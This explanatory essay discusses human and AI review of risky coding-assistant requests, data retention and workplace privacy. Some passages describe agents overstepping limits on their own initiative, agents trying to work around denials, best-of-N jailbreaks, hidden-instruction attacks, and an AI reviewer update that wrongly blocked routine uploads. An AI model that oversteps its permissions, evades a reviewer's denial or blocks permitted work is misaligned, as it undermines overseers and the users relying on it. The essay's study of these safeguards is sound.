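A reviewer who spends 20 minutes on each case, on average, can handle three an hour. If 2.9 arrive each hour, a backlog can still build up, because cases come in bunches and some take much longer than others, and the reviewer has hardly any spare time to clear it.

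In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random and review times vary widely around their average. The average time from a case's arrival to the decision, in hours, is then

average time = 1 ÷ (cases the reviewer can handle per hour − cases that arrive per hour)

| Cases arriving per hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time to a decision | Average number of open cases |
|---|---|---|---|
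| 1.5 | 50% | 40 minutes | 1 |
| 2 | 67% | 1 hour | 2 |
| 2.5 | 83% | 2 hours | 5 |
| 2.9 | 97% | 10 hours | 29 |

When cases arrive at 2.9 an hour instead of 2.5, the work increases by 16%, but people wait five times as long. At three or more an hour, the backlog keeps growing.

Sharing one queue among several reviewers helps a lot. If the firm hires five people for its 100 daily cases and they work eight hours a day, each is busy 83% of the time, but the average case takes only about 35 minutes because somebody is usually about to become free. But if the assistant starts flagging 5.8% of requests instead of 5%, the average rises to more than two hours, and at 6% the reviewers never catch up. A slight change to a classifier could easily raise the flagging rate that much.

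This also complicates the earlier escalation rule, which treats every delay as equally harmful. In a busy queue, each extra case also delays the ones behind it, so the assistant should escalate fewer borderline requests as the queue grows.

Some cases will take days no matter how many reviewers there are. To judge the keystroke recorder properly, a reviewer needs the manager's impact assessment and the notice sent to staff. Reading them might take 20 minutes, but the manager may take a week to send them.

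### Reviewers who approve without comment

The formula assumes that reviewers take the same care however long the queue gets, but they can also clear a queue by looking less closely.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI within a year. The researchers examined 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer had doubled.

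The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also left written comments on a smaller share of pull requests, down from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment as before.

The developers didn't undo a larger share of their changes than before, and He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But that measure misses flaws that nobody has noticed. For example, a patient form without access control can run for months without any visible problem. The company was also unusually keen on AI, so other firms may see less growth in code and less strain on reviewers.

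A firm that requires reviews of requests could end up with the same silent approvals. Its average waiting time would look excellent, so it should also record how often reviewers change or stop something.

The evidence from open-source projects is less consistent. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public projects from AI developers and other organisations with notable AI work. In these projects, someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The review rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, though this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. For people running fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%.

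Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found the opposite trend on GitHub. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written pull requests that projects accepted had received no human review, but by early 2026 the share was approaching the roughly 14% that is normal for human-written ones. They warn that the comparison between agents and humans can reverse depending on whether the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer. For escalation, that developer shouldn't count, because a receptionist, for example, brings no new knowledge to the review of a form they asked for.

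### What developers say about the load

In a survey of people who use coding agents, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). The survey received 203 usable responses in August and September, mostly from North America. The sample wasn't meant to be representative, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

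Half of the respondents said they require extra human review for high-risk changes, so limited escalation is already fairly common. But only 21% relied on another developer to review agent-written code. Most checked it themselves, and 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they hadn't written.

People who reviewed code carefully weren't reliably careful about approving agents' actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command, without looking closely. The figure for everyone else was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help either. Of the respondents who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference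 remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, but it doesn't show that awareness makes people careless.

A firm therefore shouldn't assume that its best code reviewers will also judge requests well, especially if they have to do it on top of their existing work.

About 65% of respondents wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. The request for the clinic's form meets both conditions, and an assistant could recognise this before writing anything.

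### Ranking changes at Meta

When reviewers can't examine everything, a firm can rank the work by risk and send them only the riskiest items. Meta does this with finished code. Its Diff Risk Score estimates how likely a change is to cause a serious incident for users.

*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta first used the score, mainly at times when an incident would be especially damaging. On weekends, when fewer engineers were around, Meta held back the riskiest 5% of changes. In very busy periods such as Black Friday, it held back the riskiest 50%. A developer could wait until the restriction ended, make the change less risky, or ask a manager to let it through for one of several standard reasons.

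The researchers tested several models on past changes. The table compares the simple statistical model Meta was using with the best language model, which they had trained on earlier changes, some of which had caused incidents. The language model's figures are calculated from its reported improvement over the simple model.

| Share of changes held back | Severe incidents caught by the simple model | Severe incidents caught by the language model |
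|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | about 26% |
| 10% | 27.9% | about 42% |
| 50% | 84.6% | about 89% |

The score has apparently improved since then. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents.

Meta now also uses the score in a system called RADAR, which decides which changes can skip human review. RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and added over 331,000 of them to Meta's code. For changes written by people, only the safest 5% qualify by default, but the limit can be 50% for some trusted automated sources. An AI reviewer must also find no sign of risk and rate its confidence at least 8 out of 10. A human always reviews code that falls under US financial reporting law.

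The changes RADAR reviewed caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate of other changes, and developers undid them a third as often. This shows that a company can take a lot of routine work away from its reviewers without an obvious rise in incidents. RADAR picks the safest changes to begin with, so the lower rates don't show that it reviews code better than people do.

Amazon's Prime Video currently blocks every change during major live events, although only about 5% of changes have historically caused incidents. It wants to use a similar ranking instead. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports that the model caught 79% of risky changes in past data with a precision of 93%. If changes during live events had the same mix of risky and safe ones, people would need to review only about 4% of them. Prime Video has not yet tested this during live events.

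### Ranking requests instead of code

The firm with 200 developers would struggle even with a ranking as good as Meta's. With the simple model from 2024, reviewing the top 5% of requests would take 33 hours a day and miss about four out of five severe incidents. If the ranking performed as well as in Meta's more recent example, reviewing the top 10% would take 67 hours a day and still miss 40% of severe incidents.

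A ranking of requests would probably be worse, because most of the information these models use doesn't exist before the code is written. Meta's simple model used the number of files and lines a change touched, how well its author knew those files, whether the files had been involved in earlier incidents, and whether the code belonged to a critical service. When the receptionist makes a first request, there are no files to assess and no record of the receptionist's work as a programmer.

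Requests to change existing software are easier to rank. If someone at Meta asks an assistant to alter the login system, the assistant can find the files it will probably edit and look up their history before it writes any code. It could do the same at the clinic once the form existed.

The language models in Meta's study also needed to learn from past incidents. Before that training, they caught fewer incidents than the simple model, even though they could read the code. To train a similar ranking of requests, a provider would need to know which requests had led to harm, and it will rarely find out. If the clinic's form leaks a year later, the clinic may never notice, and has little reason to tell the provider. A large employer could do better by linking its own requests to its incident reports.

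### Google's unhelpful flags

Google once tried marking risky files for its developers. The system predicted which files were likely to have bugs from their history of bug fixes, giving recent fixes more weight. Lewis, Lin and colleagues (2013), in *Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?*, reported no identifiable change in developers' behavior.

Conversations with developers had suggested that a useful prediction must have an obvious reason, favour files that are causing trouble now, and give people something to act on. In *Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?*, a review of the study, Peters (2013) writes that Google's system met the first two conditions but not the third.

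In *Issues with Google's Bug Prediction Algorithm*, Boyter (2015) quotes the person who wrote Google's original announcement, who compared the system's warnings to a compiler message that reads "I think this code you just wrote is probably buggy" and doesn't show where. A developer who found and fixed the problem could still see the flag, because the file had been buggy recently. Google switched the system off, partly because it risked drowning out warnings that people could use.

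The predictions were reasonably good, since developers had agreed with many of the underlying method's choices. So a request flag with only the words "high risk" could be accurate but useless to the receptionist and the reviewer. The flag should include the reason and a remedy, for instance that the form will store medical histories and needs separate staff accounts.

According to Google's announcement, bug prediction might work better inside automated tools, for example to decide which tests to run first. An assistant could likewise use a rough ranking of requests to decide how thoroughly to scan the finished code, without taking any human time.

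### Waiting for the provider

Providers' existing reviews are much slower than a 20-minute check. Anthropic aims to answer applications to its Cyber Verification Program within seven business days, though it may respond by asking for more information. Approved organisations that use Mythos through another company's cloud wait about five business days longer for access.

That is tolerable when a security firm applies once, but it would be far too slow for individual projects. Seven business days usually means at least nine calendar days, and the median app in Deng and colleagues' collection went from its first saved change to its last in 8.4 days.

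OpenAI's temporary limits on API access can last a week. A customer who thinks a limit is a mistake has to contact support, and OpenAI doesn't promise when it will reply. For a company whose product depends on the model, losing access for a week could be worse than most of the misuse a review would find.

The queue for OpenAI's verified access has reportedly been a problem too. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, a post on an individual's blog, mentions several users who waited weeks and one whose verification was blocked by false positives. These are complaints, so they don't show how long users typically wait. But if the report of the blocked verification is right, the system has a serious design fault, because the error a user needs to appeal can also prevent the appeal.

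A provider also has to decide what happens when no reviewer is available. OpenAI advises developers whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to block those actions until someone can review them. Blocking is sensible when the action is an attack on a live network. If the receptionist asks for a form on a Friday evening, the assistant could instead build it with made-up patient data and hold only the release for review on Monday.

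### AI reviewers as a first tier

An AI can review cases at any hour and pass only the difficult ones to people. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this for its coding tool Codex. The agent works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. When it tries to act outside the sandbox, a separate AI agent approves or denies the action.

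In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use of Codex, 720 needed permission to go outside the sandbox. The AI reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way forward after four of the denials and asked the user about the other three. Without the AI reviewer, users would have had to answer all 720 requests.

The AI reviewer misses some actions it should stop. In OpenAI's tests with artificial cases, it stopped 90.3% of actions in which the agent overstepped on its own initiative. It stopped 99.3% of attacks that used hidden instructions to steal data or run hostile code. When the test also included attacks that deleted or altered data, the figure fell to 90.2%, though OpenAI considered most of the additional misses minor. People and AI systems trying to fool the reviewer sometimes succeeded, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee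 of security.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a system that limits how far an agent can persist after a denial. The agent receives the reason for the denial and an instruction not to reach the same result by a workaround. Three denials in a row interrupt its work.

Judging a request is harder than judging an action. Codex's reviewer has the exact command, but an AI reviewing the clinic's request has only the few words the first assistant had. A human reviewer can phone the clinic. The AI could still clear obvious cases, such as a mock-up with invented patients, and ask the standard questions before a person gets involved.

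That preparation could matter as much as clearing cases. If it cut the reviewer's work on each case from 20 minutes to 10, a reviewer who received 2.9 cases an hour would decide the average case about 19 minutes after it arrived, instead of 10 hours after.

### When the first tier breaks

An error in an AI reviewer can affect all its users at once. According to the blog post *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, version 0.144.0 of the Codex command-line tool, released on 9 July 2026, included new instructions for its automatic reviewer. The reviewer then began to treat ordinary uploads of code to private projects as data theft, and routine publication of software packages as attacks. OpenAI restored the old instructions in version 0.144.2 on 13 July. The post quotes a release note in which OpenAI attributes the rollback to a "prompting regression". The quoted note doesn't list the actions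 the reviewer had blocked, so those details depend on the blog's account.

Human reviewers make mistakes too, but five of them are unlikely to all start making the same mistake at the same time. A fault like this would also overwhelm anyone reviewing the cases the AI passes on. Suppose the AI normally settles 90 of the firm's 100 daily flags and leaves 10 for one person, who can handle 24 in a working day. A bad update then makes it pass on 50 a day. After four working days, 104 cases are waiting. Once the AI is fixed, the reviewer needs more than seven working days to clear them while handling the usual 10 new cases a day.

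Some of Meta's controls on automatic review would limit the damage. Meta can pause automation for any source of changes that causes safety incidents, and it caps how many changes some sources can add in a day. A firm could also test new instructions on old cases before using them, and keep the previous instructions ready.

The opposite mistake, letting risky requests through, produces few complaints, so someone would have to check a random sample of the cases the AI clears. Reviewing five cases a day, at 20 minutes each, would take the firm less than two hours.

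## Who sees what a user intends to build?

Reviewers can judge planned software only if they know what the user wants to build and why. For the clinic's form, they need to know that it will hold medical histories, who will read them and when it goes online. For the keystroke recorder, they need the manager's reasons and the notice to staff. Records of this information are called intent data, and a more careful review needs more of them.

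Escalating a request to a human reviewer conflicts with zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider doesn't store a customer's requests and answers. An automated check can read a request and discard it within seconds, but a reviewer may not reach it for days, and it has to be stored until then.

### Why plans are sensitive

People often tell a coding assistant things they haven't told anyone outside their organisation. A start-up describes its product months before launch. A law firm reveals a client's merger when it asks for a program to sort the merger documents.

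A queue of held requests would also be a list of security weaknesses. If the receptionist's form is waiting because it has no login, the reviewer will have noted that flaw. An attacker who got into the queue would find many such notes, some about software that was already online.

Intent data also includes plans that people gave up. The manager might ask for a hidden recorder, read the assistant's warning and drop the idea. The request would still be on record, and an employee's lawyer could use it as evidence of what the manager had wanted to do.

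### One flagged request at Anthropic

Suppose the manager's company uses Claude Fable through the API, and the manager asks for a recorder that staff can't see. The safety classifiers flag the request and send it to a weaker model. Anthropic stores the request and the answer for 30 days, as it would have without the flag. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) applies this rule to its most capable models, on every platform that offers them, from 9 June 2026.

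Anthropic's main reason for storing the data is that some attacks only become visible across many requests. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, for example, an attacker submits the same prompt hundreds of times with small changes until one version gets past the safeguards. Anthropic also uses the data to find and reduce false positives, which benefits innocent users. It doesn't train new models on the data.

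By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations. If a conversation is flagged, a small group of approved reviewers can be given access to it, and a log that they can't alter records every time they look. The data is deleted automatically after 30 days unless the safety systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. The manager's request has been flagged, so it may be kept longer. In 2025, Anthropic's general privacy terms allowed it to keep flagged conversations for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven.

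The new rule mattered to companies that had negotiated zero data retention. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warned in June that the rule overrode those agreements and that customers could opt out only by using another model. The rule changed nothing for individual subscribers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored.

Professionals with verified access also have to accept retention, because Anthropic wants to detect misuse by people it restricts less. The only exceptions in October were organisations already exempt for Fable or Mythos.

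The condition had an odd effect on Amazon Bedrock, a service through which Amazon's cloud customers use AI models. Bedrock didn't yet support human review of automated safety flags, which the verification programme requires by default. Anthropic therefore excluded Bedrock customers from the programme, however good their credentials, unless they were exempt from data retention.

### Moving the record to the customer's cloud

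Many companies told Anthropic that they understood the reasons for retention but couldn't accept it. Some work under rules about who may see information such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. The companies wanted their own staff to examine any flag that needed human review.

*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an arrangement Anthropic announced in September 2026, in which the customer can store its conversations in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of these conversations for signs of serious misuse or stolen login details. Any flags go to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them.

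Enterprise Frontier Safeguards has launched as a public beta for eligible organisations. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that it works on Anthropic's platform, Amazon's cloud (including Bedrock) and Google's, with Microsoft's to follow. Each alert is a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or responses, so the customer's security team has to look up the conversation in its own storage.

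This suits a company that wants to catch an intruder, a dishonest employee or an AI agent that has gone too far. Pogorelec cites an operation against about 50 organisations in which an agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. A bank would want to know if its login had been stolen for such an operation.

The scheme works much less well when the organisation itself is doing something wrong. An alert about the hidden keystroke recorder would go to the manager's own company, and in a small firm the manager might be the person who reads it. Limiting the scheme to eligible organisations presumably reduces this risk, but the staff being recorded would never see the alert.

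### How OpenAI's rules compare

OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default. It keeps them longer if the law requires it or if that is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. Customers need OpenAI's approval for zero data retention.

Even with zero retention, OpenAI can block a suspicious cybersecurity request as it arrives. It can also cut off one user instead of the whole company if the company gives each person a separate code, called a safety identifier. The code doesn't have to contain a name, so OpenAI can count one person's flags without knowing who the person is, though the employer can easily find out.

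OpenAI addresses attacks spread across many requests with Private Safety Processing, which it previewed in August and began to introduce in September. According to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, when a classifier refers a request or the system samples one, the system encrypts the request and the answer and keeps them in the customer's own storage for 30 days. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). A customer who wants to appeal can choose to share more.

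| Arrangement | Where the text is kept | Can the provider's staff read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's most capable models, standard terms | With Anthropic or the cloud company, for 30 days or more | A few approved reviewers, usually after a flag |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with all options on | In the customer's cloud | No |
| OpenAI's API, standard terms | With OpenAI, for up to 30 days or more | Yes |
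| OpenAI's zero retention with Private Safety Processing | In the customer's cloud | No, apart from legal exceptions |

The last row has exceptions. OpenAI always keeps images for human review if they may show child sexual abuse, because US law requires it to report them. It can also withdraw a customer's zero retention for particular models by giving written notice. In some of these cases, it encrypts the stored text and lets no one read it unless the law requires it to. But its staff may read whatever the classifiers flag if OpenAI considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

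Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), argues that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it retains something over time. In August, Gogia saw a real difference between Anthropic, which wanted enough content to investigate a case, and OpenAI, which wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold only the alert. Anthropic's new scheme has since brought it much closer to OpenAI. Under both companies' schemes, the customer has to investigate, which a bank can do but a clinic probably can't.

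### When the provider tells the police

OpenAI's rules on referring users to the police are mainly about violence. Al-Sibai, writing for Futurism, quotes OpenAI as explaining in 2025 that a small trained team reviews the conversations of users who seem to be planning to hurt others. If the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm, OpenAI might tell the police. *Our commitment to community safety* states more firmly that the company notifies the police when there is an imminent and credible risk to others. It also describes the criteria as flexible, because a user might not mention the target, means and timing of an attack.

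The threshold for reporting users to the police is controversial. OraCore's *Why OpenAI Must Stop Treating Violent Threats as a Threshold Test* recounts how OpenAI flagged and banned an account in 2025 but decided the case didn't meet its standard for telling the police. The account's owner later carried out the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the community. OraCore wants a lower threshold. That might have helped in this case, but as with any detector for something rare, it would also lead to more reports about people who were never going to hurt anyone.

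Anthropic's retention rules don't specify when the company should contact the police. Anthropic has worked with the authorities on serious cases, including the 2025 hacking campaign that used Claude Code.

Neither example request would normally come close to meeting OpenAI's threshold. A patient form that leaks data doesn't threaten anyone with imminent violence, and neither does a recorder on office laptops, unless the manager also says something frightening about an employee.

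Governments can also ask for data themselves. OpenAI's policy (2026) is to disclose user data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens someone's life or could cause serious injury. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 formal requests for content, such as search warrants for conversations, and disclosed data in response to 62. It also received 10 emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one. These numbers are small for a company with hundreds of millions of users, but they don't include cases that OpenAI refers to the police on its own initiative.

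### When a court overrides deletion

Private lawsuits can affect far more people. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence that ChatGPT reproduced its articles. In May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output that it would otherwise have deleted, including output from chats that users had deleted themselves. The order covered users of ChatGPT's free and individual paid plans and API customers without zero data retention, hardly any of whom had anything to do with the dispute.

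OpenAI objected, but the district judge upheld the order in June. The two sides later agreed to end the general duty to preserve new conversations. That duty ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI still had to keep what it had already preserved. In a separate ruling, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld that ruling in January 2026.

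A court can therefore override a promise to delete data after 30 days. Zero data retention protected customers here, because the order didn't apply to those who had it. Storing the text in the customer's own cloud protects it a little less, since a court can order the customer to produce it.

Removing names protects plans less than it protects most other data. A request that describes a clinic's specialty, town and booking system may identify the clinic without naming it.

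### The employer as reviewer

If the employer reviews requests, no outsider needs to see them. But many employees would rather have a stranger at an AI company read their questions than have their manager read them.

Anthropic already gives administrators a log of how their organisation uses Claude Code, which they can use to track productivity. Zero data retention doesn't cover these metrics. Claude Code can also send more detailed records to the employer's own monitoring system, but these leave out the text of prompts unless someone changes a setting. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell large customers compliance tools that can export employees' conversations.

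A log of this kind is itself workplace monitoring. In the EU it falls under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the UK has kept very similar rules. Three of the requirements matter most for escalation:

- **Purpose limitation.** An employer that collects requests to find risky software can't freely reuse them for something incompatible, such as deciding whom to dismiss. The temptation is obvious, because the same log shows who asks basic questions and who works slowly.
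- **Data minimisation.** The reviewer should get only what the review needs. For the clinic's form, that means the kinds of data, the people who will have access and the launch date. It doesn't mean the whole conversation, in which the receptionist may have complained about one of the doctors.
- **Consultation.** An employer that has to assess the impact of high-risk monitoring must, where appropriate, ask for the views of staff or their representatives. German law goes further: where there is a works council, which represents the staff, the employer needs its agreement before introducing technology that can monitor behaviour or performance.

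Asking each employee for consent rarely solves the problem, because European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer.

The European Court of Human Rights set out similar principles in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). An employer had dismissed an engineer after reading messages from a work account, including some to his fiancée and his brother. The court found that Romania had failed to protect his privacy, partly because Romanian courts hadn't checked whether the employer had told him in advance how far the monitoring would go. Employees will probably use a coding assistant for private projects too, so an employer that wants to review requests should first tell them who will read what.

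The manager who wants the keystroke recorder would have to follow the same principles, and so would the security team that wants to inspect the manager's request.

### Do people hold back when someone is watching?

The best-known evidence comes from Wikipedia. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jon Penney counted monthly views of 48 articles on terrorism-related subjects such as al-Qaeda and car bombs. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's revelations about surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Views of these articles, which had been rising, then fell suddenly by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the comparison, and continued to decline. Articles on less sensitive subjects showed no similar drop.

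Reading about car bombs is legal, so many of the missing readers had probably done nothing wrong. But Penney had only total view counts, which can't show who stayed away or why. Interest in terrorism also changes with the news from month to month. The choice of articles and comparison groups matters a great deal in such a study.

Coding assistants are a very different case. A reader can easily give up one encyclopedia article, while a programmer with a deadline may have no good alternative to the assistant. Workplace monitoring also differs from secret government surveillance, since the employer knows the person and can act against them. Some developers worried that a survey on leaked passwords would get them blamed, which suggests that people at work do think about that risk.

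Request-time assessment could become less accurate if people withhold information. A receptionist who has learned that the words "medical history" lead to a three-day wait may ask for a "contact form with extra boxes". The assistant would not know that the form collects medical history, the one detail it needed. Someone who has found a security flaw in their employer's software might also hesitate to ask how to fix it if the question is recorded.

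Some reluctance to make requests is welcome when it prevents misuse. A manager who knows that others might read the request may decide not to ask for a hidden recorder. A more determined manager could instead use an open-weight model that leaves no records for others to read.

### Collecting less

The simplest way to reduce the conflict is to ask the user before sending anything to a reviewer. The assistant could show the receptionist a short summary: a form for medical histories, open to the public, with no login yet. The receptionist could correct it, remove the clinic's name and agree to send it. When users mean well, asking them would reduce detection only a little. If a fifth of receptionists refused, the average benefit of review in the earlier illustration would fall from £9,000 to £7,200 per form, still far more than the £300 cost of the delay. But review that requires consent would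 catch almost no misuse, because a manager with something to hide would refuse. More people would agree if the assistant wouldn't build the software otherwise, but it would be hard to call that a free choice.

**Checks on the user's own machine** can keep a risk assessment away from the provider. A small program could recognise that a form will store health data and ask Mozilla's questions about it. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small open-weight model that finds and masks personal information in text. A clinic could run a model like this on a request before sending it to a larger one. Masking removes patients' names, but the sensitive part of a request is often the plan itself, which the assistant has to read to build anything.

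Local checks are also easy to defeat. Someone who controls the machine can switch off the check or try different wordings until one gets through. A small model will probably miss more than a large one, and a program on one laptop can't detect that ten accounts are part of the same attack. These weaknesses matter much less for accidental risk, because the receptionist has no reason to evade the check.

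A provider could also **store only a risk label**, such as "possible spyware, high severity", and discard the text. Anthropic already keeps its classifiers' results under zero data retention, and OpenAI's alerts work in a similar way. With labels alone, a provider can count how often an account causes concern but can't check whether the classifier was right, so a user who appeals has to supply the conversation. This is a serious problem when most misuse flags are wrong, because a "possible spyware" label is damaging even to a user who only asked for a keyboard shortcut.

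Labels also fail when the user splits up the work. If the manager asks for the recorder in four innocent-looking pieces, the provider stores four labels of "ordinary". A later check could put the pieces together only if the provider had kept the text. The provider also needs the text to search last month's traffic for other people who used a newly discovered jailbreak.

**Aggregate analysis** looks for patterns across many users without showing anyone an individual conversation. Anthropic described one such system, Clio, in 2024. An AI model summarises conversations without private details, the system groups similar summaries, and analysts see only groups above a minimum size. Such a system could show that thousands of clinics are asking for patient forms and that few mention a login. A toolmaker could then add access control to its templates without learning which clinics had asked.

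The minimum group size that protects privacy also hides rare events. One person planning an attack on a hospital, or one manager with an unusual recorder, would never form a large enough group to appear. A group summary also can't be used to hold a particular clinic's form for review. Someone still has to look at that form, although the analysis can improve the one that the next receptionist gets.
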